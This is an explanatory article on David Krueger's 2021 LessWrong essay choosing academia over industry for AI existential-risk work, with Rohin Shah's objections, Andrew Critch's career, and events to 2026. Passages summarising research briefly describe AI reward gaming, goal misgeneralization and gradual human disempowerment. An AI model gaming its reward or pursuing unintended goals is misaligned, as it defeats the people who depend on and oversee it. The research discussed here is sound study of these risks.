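# David Krueger's 2021 post on choosing academia over industry, and Andrew Critch's separate path

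## Who wrote the post, and what job it was about

*AI x-risk reduction: why I chose academia over industry* is a short essay about where people should work if they fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, posted it on 14 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. He had recently got a tenure-track job (a faculty post that can lead to a permanent one) at the University of Cambridge, and he wanted to explain why he preferred it to a research job at a technology company. Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, did not write the essay, and it is not about a role there.

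Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who want to reduce that risk can join the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, or they can work in universities. In 2021, Krueger had the impression that many people working on AI x-risk thought the companies were the better place, and he argued against that view.

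### The evidence for Krueger's authorship

Krueger wrote in the post's first sentence that he had been leaning towards academia for more than three years and had "recently got a tenure track role at Cambridge". He posted under the pseudonym capybaralet. When one commenter pointed out that tenure-track jobs at top universities are very hard to get, another replied that this hardly mattered in "capybaralet's case", since he already had the offer and only had to decide whether to accept it. Krueger has since renamed the account "David Scott Krueger (formerly: capybaralet)" and describes himself there as an assistant professor at Cambridge.

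LessWrong's *Mentorship [Topic of]*, a page that collects the forum's posts on mentoring, lists the essay under that same name and gives its publication time as 17:25 UTC on 14 March 2021. The same byline appears in the Alignment Forum's *Mentorship [Topic of]*, on a companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Issue 143 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, linked to the essay ten days later, which is consistent with the listed date.

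The best evidence is Krueger's own follow-up, "An Update on Academia vs. Industry (one year into my faculty job)", which he published from the same account on 3 September 2022. Near the top, he says he wrote the 2021 essay shortly after accepting the Cambridge position. He stayed on the Cambridge faculty until 2024.

Critch says he worked full-time from 2017 to 2021 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. He had already been at a university for about four years when Krueger's post came out, so he had no similar choice to announce. He next co-founded a company, Encultured AI.

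Critch's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, don't include a similar essay either. He published eighteen posts there between December 2018 and December 2024. None is from 2021, and none is about choosing between academia and industry. The closest is an October 2024 post on his motivation for working in health technology. He also writes on LessWrong, so his Forum posts alone can't rule out that he wrote about the subject elsewhere. LessWrong's list of career posts includes "Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers", but Rob Bensinger posted it, in May 2018, almost three years before Krueger's essay.

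### Krueger, Critch and their joint report

Krueger came to the decision from graduate school. He had studied deep learning since 2013 at the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, under Yoshua Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Krueger also had industry experience from an AI safety internship at DeepMind in 2018. The interests he lists on his University of Cambridge lab page include reward modelling, which means training a system to predict what people want so that another system can learn from the predictions, and reward gaming, where a system scores well without doing what anyone wanted. He also lists preventing the deployment of socially harmful AI, which involves both governance and engineering.

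Critch took a less direct route. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 2013, with a thesis that applied algebraic geometry to causal inference and machine learning. While a student, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches decision-making techniques, and he later took leave from a postdoctoral job in Ohio to build it up. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, and spent two years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, before joining CHAI. His research included open-source game theory, the study of how programs behave towards each other when each can read the other's code.

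Critch had experience of both business and research institutes, and he had considered academic offers too. In his LessWrong biography he mentions offers of university faculty and research positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy, without giving dates. The job he held in early 2021 was a research post in a university centre, not a tenure-track professorship.

In mid-2020 the two men published a long report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which they examined twenty-nine directions of AI research and how each might help humanity survive (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Critch listed his affiliation as CHAI and Krueger listed his as Mila. When CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, it called Critch its research scientist and gave Krueger no Berkeley title. Krueger became a research affiliate of CHAI at some point, according to a later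 profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), but it gives his job as assistant professor at Cambridge.

Critch and Krueger were writing for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential risk from AI and wanted to know where to start. They did not try to prove that AI would probably cause extinction, and they declined to rank the twenty-nine directions. They remarked that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed this risk explicitly and at length. They also complained that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their own work might do, and they discussed possible bad side effects for every direction they covered. Krueger was about to look for a career in that academic culture, and he hoped, among other things, to change it.

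They sorted the research by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. The simplest case has one person (or one group acting as one) and one system. Research on that case includes making the system's reasoning transparent, learning the person's preferences and making sure the system can shut down safely. In the most complex case, many parties with different interests each rely on many systems. The dangers they described included engineering mistakes, such as a developer failing to notice that a powerful system has the wrong goals. They also included rival developers skimping on safety as they race each other, and people handing over so much to machines that they can no longer manage without them.

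### Extinction, AGI and timelines

In their report, Critch and Krueger narrowed the broad idea of existential risk to human extinction, on the grounds that the survival of the species is fairly concrete and most people agree that it matters. They thought that if extinction came within a century, human activity would almost certainly be the cause, partly because nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely something is from how often it has happened so far, giving a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s occurrences in n trials. With no extinctions in 100 centuries, that comes to 1/102 for the next one, or just under 1%. Critch and Krueger called this a naive use of the rule and took the result as a rough upper bound on the chance of natural extinction. There is no comparably reassuring record for engineered diseases, nuclear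 weapons or advanced AI, because none of them has been around for anything like 100 centuries.

Much of the debate about AI risk, including Krueger's essay, refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Critch and Krueger thought the danger could arrive before AGI, and that an AI system could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They introduced the term "prepotence", which CHAI described in its announcement as a property weaker than superintelligence, likely to appear before it, and still enough to pose a substantial existential threat. Krueger held to this view in the comments under his 2021 essay. When a reader asked about transformative AI (TAI), which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, he replied that he considered it a less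 important category than AI that creates existential risk.

Krueger treated timelines, which are estimates of how many years remain until AGI or something comparably powerful, as a possible main "crux" of his decision. A crux is a point on which changing one's mind would change the choice. Timelines matter to this choice because a professor has influence partly through students, who take years to train.

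Critch and Krueger called the timeline for advanced AI unknown and quoted a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference the year before. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Averaged together, the answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. But opinions varied widely, with respondents in Asia expecting it in 30 years and those in North America in 74. The median respondent put a 5% probability on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

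Anyone who took those averages at face value in March 2021 would have expected to have decades to build a research group. But the 10% was large enough to matter, and it fell within the first few years of a new professor's career.

### A faculty post or a company post

An assistant professor on the tenure track leads a research group, supervises doctoral students, teaches, and applies for grants to pay for this work. After some years, the university decides whether to make the job permanent. British universities name academic ranks differently, and Krueger later described his rank as "assistant professor (equivalent)".

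A research scientist at a company is an employee with a manager. They typically earn more than an academic, have more money for computing, and do little teaching or committee work. Krueger accepted these advantages as good reasons to prefer a company, along with the chance to influence decisions from inside the organisation that builds AGI, but he didn't find them decisive.

Krueger used "industry" to mean companies that do AI research, and he gave OpenAI, Google and DeepMind as examples of where people expected AGI to come from. He counted DeepMind separately from Google, though both belonged to the same parent company. He thought Google was arguably the most likely to reach AGI first, because it was bigger, published more, had more resources, and could probably take some of what it needed from DeepMind. Yet nobody who worried about x-risk seemed to be going to Google. He asked readers who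 did choose industry to consider it, and he also suggested Chinese companies, without naming any.

Krueger was predicting the advantages of being a professor, since he had not yet done the job. He was about a year into it in September 2022, so he must have started around September 2021, roughly six months after the essay. When he wrote the essay, he was at the end of a long doctorate and had spent time in one company lab, but had not yet run his own group.

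## The argument of March 2021 and the objections to it

Krueger opened *AI x-risk reduction* with the case for industry: more resources, fewer duties outside research, and a chance to influence AGI from inside the company that builds it. He preferred a university because he could train more researchers there, the work suited him, and he thought a professor was better placed to argue publicly for reducing x-risk.

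The most detailed objections came from Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and wrote the Alignment Newsletter in a personal capacity. The comment is identifiable as his because it ended with a one-sentence summary of the post, intended for the newsletter, and the same sentence appeared there under his name.

Shah thought the usual reasons for preferring industry were pretty strong, and he couldn't tell how strong Krueger thought they were. He added salary to the list, because even someone who cares only about doing good can donate much more on a typical industry salary. Krueger replied that the strength of the usual reasons depended a lot on personal fit and the kind of research, and that he had basically not considered salary. Leaving salary out explains his own decision, but it doesn't help a reader who would donate the money. For example, a company researcher who donated enough to fund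 a doctoral student would recover some of the advantage Krueger claimed for academia.

Another reader asked whether you would have more influence inside the project that will eventually build transformative AI, or inside one of the leading projects, than at a university. Krueger said yes, but added that it's hard to know whether you have found that project. How much this concession matters depends on how well people can predict which project will lead. Someone who gives a company a one in four chance of leading should count only about a quarter of the influence they would have there if it led. They could change employers once the leader became clear, but they would probably have less influence as a late arrival.

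### Ten new researchers in five years, or three

Krueger's "quick estimate" was that an academic can produce about 10 new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three. He thought this would lead to a much higher rate of exponential growth, since the new researchers can train others. He also expected teaching and other academic activities to have an effect, possibly a significant one, that would be hard to measure.

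He didn't work the estimate through. The illustration here assumes two five-year rounds, and that everyone who completes the training goes on to train others at the same rate. In academia, one person trains 10 others in the first round, making 11 people, and each of them trains 10 more in the second, for a total of 121. In industry, one person becomes four and then 16. The academic total is 2.75 times the industry total after five years and about 7.6 times after ten.

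Most people with doctorates don't become professors, however. Suppose all 10 of the professor's first trainees take jobs in industry. In the second round they train three people each, and the professor trains another 10, which brings the total to 51, including the professor. This is far below 121 but more than three times the 16 there would be if the professor had worked in industry too.

These totals depend on the trainees being ready to train others as soon as each round ends, and a doctorate makes that unlikely. If the professor takes on two students a year, which gives Krueger's 10 in five years, and each student needs four years to finish, only four of the 10 have finished by the end of the fifth year. If the first two graduates then spend two years in postdoctoral jobs, they start their own groups six years after the professor began, and their first students finish four years later.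 By then the professor has produced 14 graduates, and the first two of those have produced four more. Counting the professor, that makes 19 people instead of 121, even if every graduate gets a faculty job right after the postdoctoral years.

Delays matter in industry too, but they may be shorter there because many recruits arrive with a doctorate. If a company trainee needed two years before mentoring others at Krueger's rate, one person would become about 26 in ten years, which is more than 19. This calculation is generous to industry, because junior employees often can't choose to take on trainees and because it ignores the years that some university spent preparing the recruits. Still, besides the ratio of 10 to three, the mentorship argument needs an estimate of how soon trainees start to train others, which Krueger didn't give.

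The figure of 10 is plausible for a professor with funding. A professor who takes on two new students a year, each staying four years, has a group of about eight. Krueger had seven PhD students at Cambridge when he gave the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*.

Shah made a different objection, that mentoring isn't the main way a field grows. He expected more growth from good research that "exposes more surface area for people to tackle". People can get general research training from an ordinary doctoral programme, but they also need problems that someone has made clear enough to work on. Shah acknowledged that in much of his own research he tried to clarify the concepts of the whole field, and that this argument might not apply to Krueger.

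Krueger didn't respond to this point, although his 2020 report with Critch included some work of that kind. An extra student is worth more if the field is short of trained researchers than if it is short of good problems, because a trained researcher without a good problem may contribute little. Neither man offered evidence in 2021 about which shortage the field had.

One commenter doubted that more researchers would help much. He thought AGI would need immense software and hardware infrastructure and a huge budget, and that automated systems would find better algorithms than people could. He expected exponential progress to come from software that uses early advances in AI to make further ones. Krueger didn't reply to him either. The commenter was talking about building AGI, so his argument only counts against training safety researchers if machines can take over their work too.

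### Temperament and a public platform

Krueger's second reason was personal. He didn't like coding much, though he thought most people in the field did, and he wasn't a theoretician. He described himself as an extrovert and a "big picture" person with far too many ideas to pursue effectively on his own. He liked the thought of spending most of his time managing others, writing and giving talks, and he disliked having a boss.

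Personal fit is a good reason for Krueger to choose academia, but it could be just as good a reason for a researcher who loves writing code and hates applying for grants to choose a company. Shah set personal fit aside for this reason when he said the post's arguments hadn't persuaded him about his own case.

Krueger's third reason was that academia makes a better "bully pulpit", a position that gives someone a good chance of being heard. Part of his argument was that a tenure-track job at a top-20 institution had higher status than a research scientist's job at a company. He also thought many academics were somewhat suspicious of people employed by big technology companies and saw them as sell-outs or shills. An academic who wanted to persuade other academics to take x-risk seriously would avoid that suspicion.

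Krueger also worried about what an employee could say. He wrote that technology companies don't support many forms of outspoken advocacy and are unlikely to support governance that threatens their core business. He thought radical governance solutions were likely to be necessary, along with political activism in alliance with critics of big tech. He didn't think any of the companies had shown a credible enough commitment to reducing x-risk or to knowing what steps that would take.

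If Krueger was right about governance, the argument for influence from the inside has a problem. An employee may persuade a company to test a system for longer or to delay a release, but will find it much harder to persuade the company to support a law that would stop it from building the system. Shah found the bully pulpit argument the most persuasive of Krueger's arguments for academia, but he was pretty uncertain whether radical governance or political activism would be necessary. Someone who shares Shah's uncertainty can still value a professor's freedom to speak, but has less reason to give up a job inside the leading company for it.

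Krueger's last point about advocacy was that tenure gives much better job security than employment at a technology company. But a new assistant professor doesn't have tenure. Until the university grants it, a controversial campaign could put the job at risk, and campaigning takes time away from the papers and grants that the university will judge. Full protection comes only after some years, so this advantage also depends on timelines.

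### The odds of getting such a job

The difficulty of getting a tenure-track job no longer mattered to Krueger, but it matters a great deal to a student deciding what to aim for. The commenter who raised it guessed that a research scientist's job is easier to get. Another commenter thought that trying for a faculty job was fairly safe, because the two paths are very similar, give or take two years of postdoctoral work, and someone who doesn't get the faculty job can "fail" gracefully into a research scientist's job. On that view, trying means perhaps two years in a less well-paid position, which is a bigger sacrifice for someone who expects AGI soon.

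A reader asked Krueger whether he would still recommend academia if the offer came from the "University of Nowhere". He replied that his own cut-off was probably between the top 50 and the top 100, and that he had been prepared to go anywhere in the world. He would definitely have reconsidered if he couldn't have got into the top 100. He thought being willing to move anywhere made it much easier to find a place with a high expected value, though perhaps as a much bigger gamble.

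Krueger had claimed that professors at top-20 universities have higher status than company researchers, but his cut-off was well below the top 20. At a university ranked 80th, a professor can still train students and work without a boss, but the claim about status is weaker and the best students may be harder to attract. Anyone applying his reasoning to a less famous university would have to rely more on mentorship and fit.

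### How soon a professor's work pays off

Krueger listed three cruxes for the choice: timelines, personal fit, and the expected source of one's impact. Many people thought academia made sense only on longer timelines, and he agreed this was likely true to some extent. But he thought academia "starts to look like a clear win within 5-10 years", so only someone quite confident in very short timelines should think industry was the better choice.

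The 5-to-10-year range is the time it takes for academia to become clearly the better choice, counting from the start of a tenure-track job. For someone starting in autumn 2021, it runs from 2026 to 2031. When a reader asked whether it would be more like 10 to 15 years for someone who had yet to begin a PhD, Krueger said yes. A student starting a doctorate in 2021 would therefore have had to wait until between 2031 and 2036. Many people who wanted advice on this choice were at that earlier stage, and choosing academia was a much bigger bet on longer timelines for them than for Krueger.

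He had another reason to discount short timelines. He was quite pessimistic about humanity's chances if AGI came that soon, and he thought people had more leverage if it came later. He wrote that it might therefore make sense to hope for a world where AGI was at least a decade away.

Krueger's reasoning can be written as an inequality, though he didn't use algebra himself. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives too soon for an academic career to pay off. Let *S* be how much more good a person would do in industry in that case, and *L* how much more they would do in academia if AGI comes later. Academia is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *pS*. If *S* and *L* are equal, industry is better only when *p* is above 50%. If there is so little hope on short timelines that *S* is only a third of *L*, industry is better only when *p* is above 75%.

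This is why Krueger could take short timelines seriously and still choose academia. His pessimism bears only on where people's efforts would do the most good, not on how far away AGI is, and the argument depends on his being right that little can be done if time is short. Someone who thought a few well-placed researchers could make a big difference inside a company in the last years before AGI would give *S* a much higher value.

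Shah also suggested that early research may have more impact than later research, a consideration he hadn't noticed in the post. He believed he would do better and faster research in industry. If so, going there would bring forward the work that matters most. This favours industry even if AGI is decades away, because an early result can affect what many later researchers choose to study. A new professor has to spend part of those early years preparing courses, applying for money and recruiting students. Krueger didn't answer this point either, and it is difficult for him because it reduces *L* as well as raising *S*.

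### One's own research, or influence on others

Krueger used the expected source of impact to mean whether someone expects to do more good through research they conduct or lead, or through their influence on others. He counted both mentoring students and "winning hearts and minds" among researchers and important decision makers as influence. He thought influence could easily be the bigger source of impact for most people, and he wanted more people working on x-risk to focus on it.

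Krueger saw a strong case for direct research only for people who had a clear research agenda and a model of how it would substantially reduce x-risk. They also had to believe, after examining the question well, that their counterfactual impact was large, meaning that the work would go much worse without them. Krueger didn't think he fitted that description. All the technical research he could imagine doing seemed to him to have a fairly marginal impact.

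Krueger's modesty about his own technical work makes his mentorship argument harder to defend. If an experienced researcher can add only a little through such work, it isn't obvious why 10 people he has trained would add much more than 10 times that small amount. Some of them might have better ideas than his, or might go on to influence decisions at a company or in government, and his case for training them depends on such possibilities as well as on how many he trains.

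Access to computing power is another difficulty. One commenter asked about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, where many people thought industry had done almost all the high-impact work of the previous three years. Even safety research in this field seemed much easier with access to larger models. The commenter's examples were debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers, and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI systems and researchers then train a new system to imitate the result. Both are hard to test without good language models. A professor in this field might have no impact except through graduates who went to work at companies.

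Krueger suggested that academics could form partnerships with industry or push for large amounts of government money. He was also more optimistic than most people about toy problems, which are small, simplified versions of real ones, even for research on debate. And he thought scaling laws could help. These describe how a model's performance changes with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, so researchers can use experiments on small models to predict how larger ones will perform.

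Each of these answers is only partial. A professor who depends on a company for access to its models is less free to campaign against it, and so loses some of the independence Krueger valued. Scaling laws predict a model's average error better than they predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. The gap in resources between academia and industry has also become very large. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Krueger told the publication that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models.

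Even so, the commenter's scenario is close to the case where all of a professor's students go to industry, for which the total was 51 against 16. A professor can accept that companies will do the most important experiments and still think it worthwhile to train the people who will run those experiments. It is harder to say how good that training can be if the students never work with the largest models.

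Krueger had compared only academia and industry, and another reader wondered whether there should be a "something else" category. A person who expects to have most of their impact through advocacy might be able to speak as freely at a nonprofit as they could as a professor, though with less academic status and probably fewer students.

Krueger ended the post by saying that he had discussed the choice with a good number of people and had generally found his arguments for academia stronger than theirs for industry. He thought many of them would probably agree. Shah replied that he believed he was one of those people and didn't agree, at least about his own case. Krueger admitted that he had been unclear and added a correction to the post. He had meant that, on average, people came out of these conversations valuing academia more than they had before. He believed this was true and important,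 but he wasn't very confident in it and told readers to take it "with a grain of salt", since he was giving no evidence. The corrected claim is much weaker than the original, because people can think better of academia after talking to someone who has just chosen it and still decide, as Shah did, that industry is the better place for them.

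## What happened to Krueger's reasons, 2021 to 2026

Krueger built up his Cambridge group quickly. He was supervising seven PhD students by 7 January 2023, when Trazzi (2023) published an interview with him, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*. He had looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and he wanted to put them together and "just see what happens" rather than give them a research agenda to carry out.

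While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive role. He told Trazzi that he didn't think anyone could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, well enough for existential safety. People would therefore have to agree not to build or deploy some systems, which would require wide support among academics and the public.

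In 2023, Krueger initiated the Statement on AI Risk, which the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety published that May. It is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, hundreds of other researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. Krueger told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had hoped for a bigger reaction from governments. He joined the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute as a research director and left in early 2024, after about six months.

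That July, on the panel *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), he said he would return to Montreal as a faculty member in September. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave him one of its AI chairs in 2025. That year he also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people in all areas. He took leave from his faculty job for 2026 and wasn't accepting new students.

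### The update of September 2022

Krueger posted his update on academia and industry on 3 September 2022, after many conversations with people considering applying for PhDs. In it he defended academic standards, which had not been among his main reasons in 2021. He thought researchers could bring unfashionable ideas into academia if they treated them with enough technical rigour. He considered rigorous work much more valuable because machine learning researchers can build on it, and because it is much harder to know whether you are making progress without such standards. He compared LessWrong and the Alignment Forum to a badly functioning social science, where personality and celebrity had too much influence over which research people admired.

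One reader agreed about rigour but thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative research. Another replied that the rigour directly caused the dismissiveness, and that the harm is hard to see because nobody can point to progress that didn't happen. Krueger returned to the subject in March 2023. According to Transformer, when he asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. If the first answer was typical, these researchers weren't trying to persuade the wider field, and persuading it was much of what Krueger wanted from an academic career.

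Krueger also extended his argument about timelines. He now thought it was a mistake to plan only for the timelines that seemed most likely, without considering where one's efforts would make a difference and how many others were already working on the same case. He found it plausible that humanity was "just screwed" on short timelines, and thought they might also be less neglected because so many people were concentrating on them.

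A reader countered that one person's work would matter far more if AGI came soon, because the field would be more neglected. If the field kept growing at its current pace, a world in which AGI took 20 years might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as one in which it took five. (This implies growth of nearly 60% a year.) After allowing for other considerations, the reader discounted later impact by a factor of about 10 per decade. A second reader would have guessed a factor of three to five.

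These discounts make a big difference to the choice. Suppose that, before any discount, academia's advantage if AGI comes late would equal industry's advantage if it comes soon. With a tenfold discount, academia is better only if the chance that AGI comes before an academic career produces its benefits is below 1/11, or about 9%. With a threefold discount, the threshold is 25%. In 2021, Krueger thought that only someone quite confident in very short timelines should prefer industry, but with either discount, someone could prefer industry while thinking such timelines unlikely. The first reader accepted that very effective field-building could outweigh the discount, so the choice depends heavily on how well professors train people.

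### Krueger's students

There appears to be no public count of the researchers Krueger has trained or where they went to work. He took on seven PhD students in about 16 months, a faster pace than the 10 new researchers in five years he had estimated, but some may not finish their doctorates or stay in the field. His prediction of exponential growth is still untested, because even students who joined him in autumn 2021 are unlikely to start their own groups before autumn 2027.

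There is now better evidence than Krueger and Shah had in 2021 about whether the field needs more people like Krueger. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the publication that "Academia is not hurting for students". If students are plentiful, the field gains more from another good supervisor than from another applicant.

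This supports Krueger's reason for becoming a professor, but it makes the decision to stop taking students a greater loss. Other supervisors have stopped too. One LessWrong commenter complained that many of the academics willing to supervise PhDs in AI safety were "evaporating" into industry, but still thought academia was the only system that would produce good researchers at scale over the next few years. Another commenter offered to bet that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Both could be right if companies mostly hire people with doctorates and retrain them, because the same people would then count as trained by both.

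Krueger has also done some of the clarifying research that Shah thought made a field grow. In June 2024 he posted a link to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long survey he wrote with many co-authors. It describes 18 challenges and lists more than 200 research questions that new researchers could start on. A professor can both train people and find problems for them to work on, although time for each is limited.

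### Speaking as a professor

Krueger's time in government is the most direct test of his claim that an employer can limit what a person says. He told Mattila he left the UK institute mainly because he couldn't continue his public outreach there and because its work seemed inadequate to the risk. His worry about speaking freely therefore applies to government as well as to the technology firms he had in mind in 2021. He still had an academic job to return to. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, described him in November 2023 as an assistant professor there and the leader of a research group, in *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*

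Company researchers face limits as well. Transformer found that OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish and post online around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Some researchers avoided projects they thought they wouldn't be allowed to publish. The former employee said claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers. This is one anonymous person's account of one company, but it is very close to what Krueger had feared.

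In July 2026, though, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" that research. Many added personal comments, some of them outspoken. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

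Krueger thought companies were unlikely to support governance that threatened their core business, and the statement is evidence that he was too pessimistic. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and an employee risks much less by signing a statement alongside the company's leaders than by criticising them. The signatories also asked for the tools to slow AI down in case the world needs them, not for a slowdown to start.

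In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Krueger told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that such calls were "very, very welcome" but didn't go far enough or fast enough. He demanded an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". He has also proposed getting rid of the giant AI data centres, the most recent chips and the factories that can make them. An AI company probably wouldn't pay a researcher to campaign for these measures.

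It is harder to say how much Krueger's advocacy depends on being a professor, but he and others often mention the title. He introduced himself as "a machine learning professor" when he testified to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, where he called for immediate action to slow or pause AI development and said it should be every country's top foreign policy priority. Evitable's donation page calls Krueger, its founder, an "AI professor". Vennavally-Rao also mentioned Krueger's Montreal job, although he was on leave from it that year.

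People probably listen to Krueger more readily because he is a professor, but he has other credentials. He has worked in deep learning since 2013, and the 2023 statement made him better known. Much of that statement's authority came from its signatories, several of whom ran companies. Senior researchers who leave industry can also attract attention without taking an academic job. When Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and people all over the world paid attention. Few employees are as famous as Hinton, so a professorship probably helps someone like Krueger more, since he was at the start of his career in 2021.

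Academics also faced pressure over what they said. Krueger told the Canadian committee that extinction from AI had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He talked about it anyway and still got a faculty job, but other young academics may have decided to keep quiet. Even though a university might not forbid a researcher to say something, the colleagues who decide on jobs and grants can still penalize them for saying it.

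By 2026, Krueger was doing his advocacy mainly through a nonprofit, Evitable, whose core message is that AI "is not inevitable, it is a political choice". Its staff and advisers, who include a professional publicist, have worked on media appearances, message testing and accessible explanations of the risks, and they plan to train other advocates. A university department doesn't usually offer any of this, and a full-time campaign leaves little time for teaching. In 2021, a reader had suggested adding a "something else" category to Krueger's comparison of academia and industry, and Evitable belongs in that category. His faculty position gave him a title and, because he took leave instead of resigning, a job to return to.

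### What a university can't afford

Most AI researchers had already chosen industry over academia when Krueger wrote his post. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay, and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

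Researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year, on average, and filed far more patents. Their earnings rose by 63% compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia. The difference was much larger among top earners. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and later $1.94 million, while the best-paid 1% in academia went from $301,000 to $392,000.

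The fall in publishing supports Krueger's view that someone who wants to influence other researchers should stay at a university. The restrictions that Transformer described can't explain all of the fall, because companies introduced them around 2022. People who move to a company may work on products, keep results secret for commercial reasons or have less need for papers to get promoted. The study covers AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. A safety researcher who publishes nothing can still do a lot of good by making a widely used model safer.

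The pay gap strengthens Shah's point that people in industry can donate more. Transformer reports that the average stipend for a computer science PhD is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. An employee earning that median could cover a student's stipend by donating a fifth of their salary, though this wouldn't cover fees or computing. The student would still need a supervisor, and good supervisors are hard to find.

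Lack of access to the best models is a bigger problem for academics than pay. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a forum post about jobs at leading AI companies, lists kinds of safety research that benefit greatly from this access. Researchers need it to test whether a new model has dangerous abilities, or to study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Krueger told Transformer that, for some researchers, work without it feels less relevant. But access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

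Krueger had made a similar point in his 2022 update. He had the impression that large models were still clunky to work with inside the companies, that retraining them was very expensive, and that companies favoured big group projects, which he assumed managers directed. He invited people at the companies to correct him, and a reader replied about DeepMind. The reader said Krueger was mostly wrong about the managers, and also about the clunkiness, because staff could usually use tools that colleagues had already written. The reader agreed that retraining was expensive and said group projects were more common than in academia.

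Some of the best-known work from his Cambridge years didn't need a leading model. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), he and four co-authors studied systems that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In one example, a simple video game, the coin always sat at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the trained player often ignored it and ran to the end. Krueger had defended work on this kind of toy problem in 2021, and researchers still use the idea of goal misgeneralization to think about much larger systems.

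Another 2022 paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, was mathematical. Krueger and his co-authors asked when it is safe to train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. They called a proxy ungameable if no change in behaviour could raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. They proved that if the system can choose any behaviour at all, a proxy is ungameable only when one of the two scores never varies or both rank every behaviour in the same order. In January 2025, he and others published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also needed no computing. They argued that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that humans could gradually lose control of society as AI takes over that work.

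A professor can still do influential research with modest resources, especially on concepts and theory. Such work can't show whether a particular new model is dangerous, and the few people who can test that mostly work for AI companies or depend on them for access.

### The 5-to-10-year window

Krueger's window for academia to become the clear winner runs from March 2026 to March 2031 if counted from his essay, or about half a year later if counted from the start of the job. Anyone who ruled out academia in 2021 because they expected superhuman AI within five years was too pessimistic, at least by Krueger's estimates, since in 2026 he still thought it was some years away.

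The rest of the window looks less secure. In January 2026, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence in every area in roughly five years if nothing changed, or around the start of 2031. He gave the Canadian committee the same figure. In his interviews with Mattila that April and June, he said superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years, or by about the middle of 2030, with superhuman robots perhaps four years later or sooner. So he now expects superhuman AI at about the time by which he had thought academia would certainly be the better choice.

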